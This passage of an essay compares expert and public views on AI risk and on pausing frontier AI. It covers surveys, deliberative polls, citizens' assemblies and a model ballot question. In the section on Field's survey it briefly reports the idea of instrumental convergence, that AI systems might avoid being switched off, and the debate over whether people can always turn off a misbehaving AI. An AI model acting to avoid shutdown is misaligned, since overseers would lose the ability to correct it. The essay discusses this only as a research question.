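For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany, to rate the 71 statements from their German survey. The table compares the average ratings on the same scale from −100 to 100.

| Average rating | AI academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
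| Likelihood within ten years | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall (bad to good) | −4 | −20 |

The public and the academics largely agreed about which developments were more likely than others (a correlation of 0.73). But the public thought AI was more likely to escape human control or destroy humanity than the academics did. The academics thought it more likely that AI would improve people's health and that it would favour some groups of people over others.

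The groups also weighed risk and benefit differently. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk in the academics' overall ratings, and about twice as much in the public's. These formulas reproduce the averages:

Academics: overall = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: overall = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

We can use them to ask what would happen if the public accepted the academics' ratings of risk and benefit but kept its own way of weighing them. The result is

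−3.6 − (0.361 × 19.3) + (0.703 × 15.3) ≈ 0,

slightly more favourable than the academics' own view. If the academics accepted the public's ratings, their formula would give −20, the same as the public's actual view. The groups therefore seem to disagree about AI because they expect different things from it, and hardly at all because the public gives risk more weight.

That supports Sunstein less than it seems to. People with conflicting expectations can't all be right, but the survey asked about risk "for yourself personally", and AI might well endanger an illustrator's living more than a professor's. The ratings can also reflect values. Someone who believes that only people should judge people may call an AI judge useless however accurate it is.

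The academics were not all experts either. Brauner and colleagues recruited them through their own networks and from lists of authors, and 62 of the 119 described their knowledge of AI as basic or well informed rather than expert. Even someone who understands neural networks well may know little about courts or the labour market.

### What AI experts want, and their own biases

A government that left the pace of AI to experts would have to decide which experts to believe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI. Field asked them when to build artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They could answer never, "eventually, but not soon", soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible.

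Most AI safety researchers in the survey chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry respondents were more divided, with 36% in favour of rapid development. Only a tenth of those invited took part, fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The survey is therefore a poor estimate of how many experts hold each view, but it suggests that a consensus on timing is unlikely.

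Part of the disagreement is about facts. Respondents who wanted such AI soon tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (3.4 on a five-point scale), while those who never wanted it tended to disagree (1.8). Many also didn't know the arguments for worrying. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. The arguments may persuade people who hear them, or people who are already worried may look for them.

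Experts also have interests. An engineer may own shares in an AI company that would lose value during a pause. A safety researcher may depend on donors who think AI is dangerous, and an academic may hope that a pause would help universities catch up with industry. These interests are a reason to ask for experts' evidence and to consult people with opposing interests. They don't refute what the experts say, just as a voter's dread doesn't refute her argument about switching off AI.

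Expertise does not remove framing effects either. In a 1982 study, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked physicians to choose between two treatments for lung cancer. 84% of the physicians preferred surgery when they saw survival rates, but only 50% did when they saw the same data as death rates. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on AI researchers. Davies and Roy-Stang predict that AI developers will plan for the harms that come to mind first, and recommend that teams list more possible risks before choosing which to work on.

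### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

A government could give people information and time to think, then ask their opinions again, instead of discounting them. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a group chosen to resemble the population, give them briefing materials, let them discuss the subject and question experts, and survey them again. A control group answers the surveys without deliberating, so the organisers can see how much opinion would have changed anyway.

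Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues ran such a poll in Norway in 2022 (*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, 2024). It covered using AI to help decide where refugees should settle, whom to invite to a meeting about returning to work after sick leave, and which prisoners to parole. Participants read about these uses, discussed them in small groups and voted on which questions to put to the experts. The table, from the study's supplement, gives average support on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

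| Use of AI | 118 participants, before | After | 89 controls, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Participants' support rose by 0.85 to 1.0 points relative to the control group, or roughly 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large change for one day. But the participants were unusual. The researchers drew about 24,000 names at random, and only 207 people took part. Of these, 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone on the list.

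A larger exercise had a similar result. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave, including whether people should be able to use them for romantic relationships. Participants heard arguments for and against each proposal and questioned competing experts. Afterwards they were more positive about AI, and the views of users and non-users were closer together. The study had control groups, but Meta, which makes chatbots, helped to organise it.

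The pace of AI came up at a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of the 734 who answered its survey, 177 volunteered for the assembly, and the organisers chose 40 of them by weighted lottery. Over four days, the 40 heard from the centre's Marcel Salathé, two members of parliament and a speaker from the association CH++, and then wrote 20 proposals.

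They said that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and asked politicians to act without delay. Their proposals included a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, but not a pause or slowdown in AI development. They also asked for long-term funding of AI research and named EPFL as an example.

On average, participants in an exit survey rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and said they had become more favourable to AI. Without a control group, we can't tell how much of that change came from the assembly. The organisers may have been fair, but an assembly that heard from someone who wanted AI paused might have produced different proposals.

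Smaller and narrower exercises have dealt with regulation. Connected by Data (2024) brought together 11 randomly selected members of the British public to review events held around the government's 2023 AI summit. The panel's first recommendation was a global governing body for AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll, with control groups, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed rules for AI that makes decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. The poll concerned Colorado's consumer law, which covers these systems rather than the general-purpose models that a pause would stop.

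None of these exercises measured a bias before and after people deliberated, so we know opinions changed but not whether any bias shrank. The Norwegians may have lost an exaggerated fear of AI or come to trust it too much. The direction of the change may also depend on what people hear. In Norway, people learned how AI might help officials and became more supportive, while the audience at the Harvard event on extinction became more worried.

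The closest parallel to a vote on a pause concerns nuclear power. In 2017 the South Korean government stopped work on two half-built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to resume it. About 36% were undecided at first and about 3% after three days of deliberation. Yet *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that, among those who took a side, the share in favour of resuming hardly changed. It was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after the panel had studied the materials, and 59.2% at the end. Just over half of the panel also wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run. Panel members could want less of a technology without wanting to halt a particular project, and polls on whether AI is "too fast" don't distinguish between these views.

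Deliberation can reduce some biases. In 2004 James Druckman repeated experiments like the one about the disease that would kill 600 people, but let some participants discuss the problem with people who had read the opposite description. The framing effect largely disappeared among those participants. Researchers could run the same test in a deliberative poll on AI by giving random halves of the panel two equivalent descriptions of a pause, before and after the discussions. If the gap in support between the halves fell from 12 points to 4, deliberation would have made people more consistent, whether overall support for the pause rose or fell.

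Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a global citizens' assembly independent of governments and AI companies. They think the United States and China would each prefer a shared slowdown to a lead that might ruin everyone, and race only because they don't trust each other. An assembly might give leaders who already want an agreement a respectable reason to make one, but it would have no power over a leader who preferred the lead to a shared slowdown.

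### Remedies and their evidence

A pollster can deal with omission bias by telling half the respondents that AI development continues by default and the other half that it stops by default. If 58% of the first half and 66% of the second support a pause, the eight-point gap measures the effect of the default, and the average, 62%, is a reasonable estimate of support without it. The respondents are still biased, but averaging cancels out the bias if it is equally strong in both versions. Davies and Roy-Stang recommend the same principle for order effects, such as the advantage of being first or last on a ballot paper.

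Describing the downsides of haste and delay together should reduce opportunity cost neglect, though such reminders have a small effect on average. Program for Public Consultation (2024) gave respondents a balanced briefing of this kind, first on how AI might help to create life-saving drugs, find tumours earlier and prevent road deaths, and then on concerns. A better version would reverse the order for half of the respondents, since people tend to remember best what they read first and last.

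Numbers convey probability more clearly than words. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues found that many readers of a climate report took "very likely" to mean something much less probable than the 90% or more its authors intended. Using counts instead of percentages can also make calculations easier. In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems such as working out how many women with a positive mammogram have cancer. People solved 16% of the problems when the information came as percentages, and 46% when it came as counts, such as numbers of women.

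But frequencies can also frighten people. In 2000 Paul Slovic and colleagues asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those told how many of every 100 similar patients would become violent, 41% refused, compared with 21% of those given the same risk as a percentage. A briefing on AI should therefore use the same format for the dangers of going ahead and of waiting. It should also give a range of estimates, because nobody knows these risks well enough to give a single frequency.

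A briefing could also describe a pause under several AI timelines, such as AI outperforming most professionals by 2030, around 2050, or not this century. A two-year pause that begins in 2028 might delay such AI in the first case and make little difference in the others. Davies and Roy-Stang cite experiments in which graphs and repeated sampling from a range of outcomes improved people's judgements of probability. They suggest letting students sample possible paths of AI development in the same way. Sampling might make people less sure of their own forecasts, but Menon and Zhang's experiment gives little reason to expect large changes in the policies they support.

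### A model ballot question

The United States has no national referendums, so the following question would suit an advisory vote in a state, a deliberative poll or an ordinary survey.

> Which law should Congress pass for 2028 and 2029?
>
> ☐ A law that permits companies to train AI models with more computing power than any company used before 2028. AI could then kill many people whom more time for safety research might have saved.
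>
> ☐ A law that prohibits companies from training AI models with more computing power than any company used before 2028. Diseases could then kill many people whom faster AI development might have saved.
>
> Under either law, companies could keep offering existing models and would have to pass the same safety tests before releasing new ones. Other countries could continue this training.

Congress would have to pass a law whichever option wins, so neither answer amounts to doing nothing. Half the ballots would list the prohibition first. Voters would choose between two statements instead of answering yes or no, which avoids agreement bias. Britain's Electoral Commission recommended a similar change before the 2016 referendum on European Union membership because the original question mentioned only remaining, so the ballot paper offered "remain" and "leave".

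The law does not use the words "pause" or "ban", because one sounds milder than the other and voters can judge the rule from its description. It has a fixed end date, so nobody has to judge when AI has become safe. It refers to computing power, which inspectors can measure, and avoids the ambiguous word "superintelligence". The drawback is that companies could still improve their models without using more computing power, so the law would slow AI development but not stop it.

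Both laws require the same safety tests because the AI Policy Institute's survey suggests that some people would otherwise vote for the prohibition merely to get some regulation. This leaves no suitable option for a voter who wants no tests. A second question could cover the tests, much as New Zealand used two questions in 1992 to ask voters whether to change the electoral system and which new system they would prefer.

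The ballot mentions the deaths that could result from each option, using two sentences of the same form. The phrase "many people" leaves out the most extreme hope, that AI might cure ageing, and the most extreme fear, that it might kill everyone. Supporters of a pause could fairly object that similar sentences make the two dangers look equally large. But any figure on the ballot would favour the side whose experts supplied it, so the estimates, with their ranges and several timelines, belong in a booklet that both campaigns have checked. Voters with moral objections to AI, or to restricting it, can vote on those grounds even if the ballot doesn't list them.

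The sentence about other countries will probably lose the prohibition some votes. It is still necessary, because a pause that rivals ignore is a different policy from one they join. If China had agreed to the same limits, the sentence would need to include that and describe the inspections.

Before using the ballot question, officials should test it on random groups of at least 1,000 people, changing one sentence at a time. They could ask supporters and opponents of a pause to write the alternative versions. If replacing "prohibits" with "pauses" moved the result by more than about four points, the word choice would be influencing voters, and officials would need another word.
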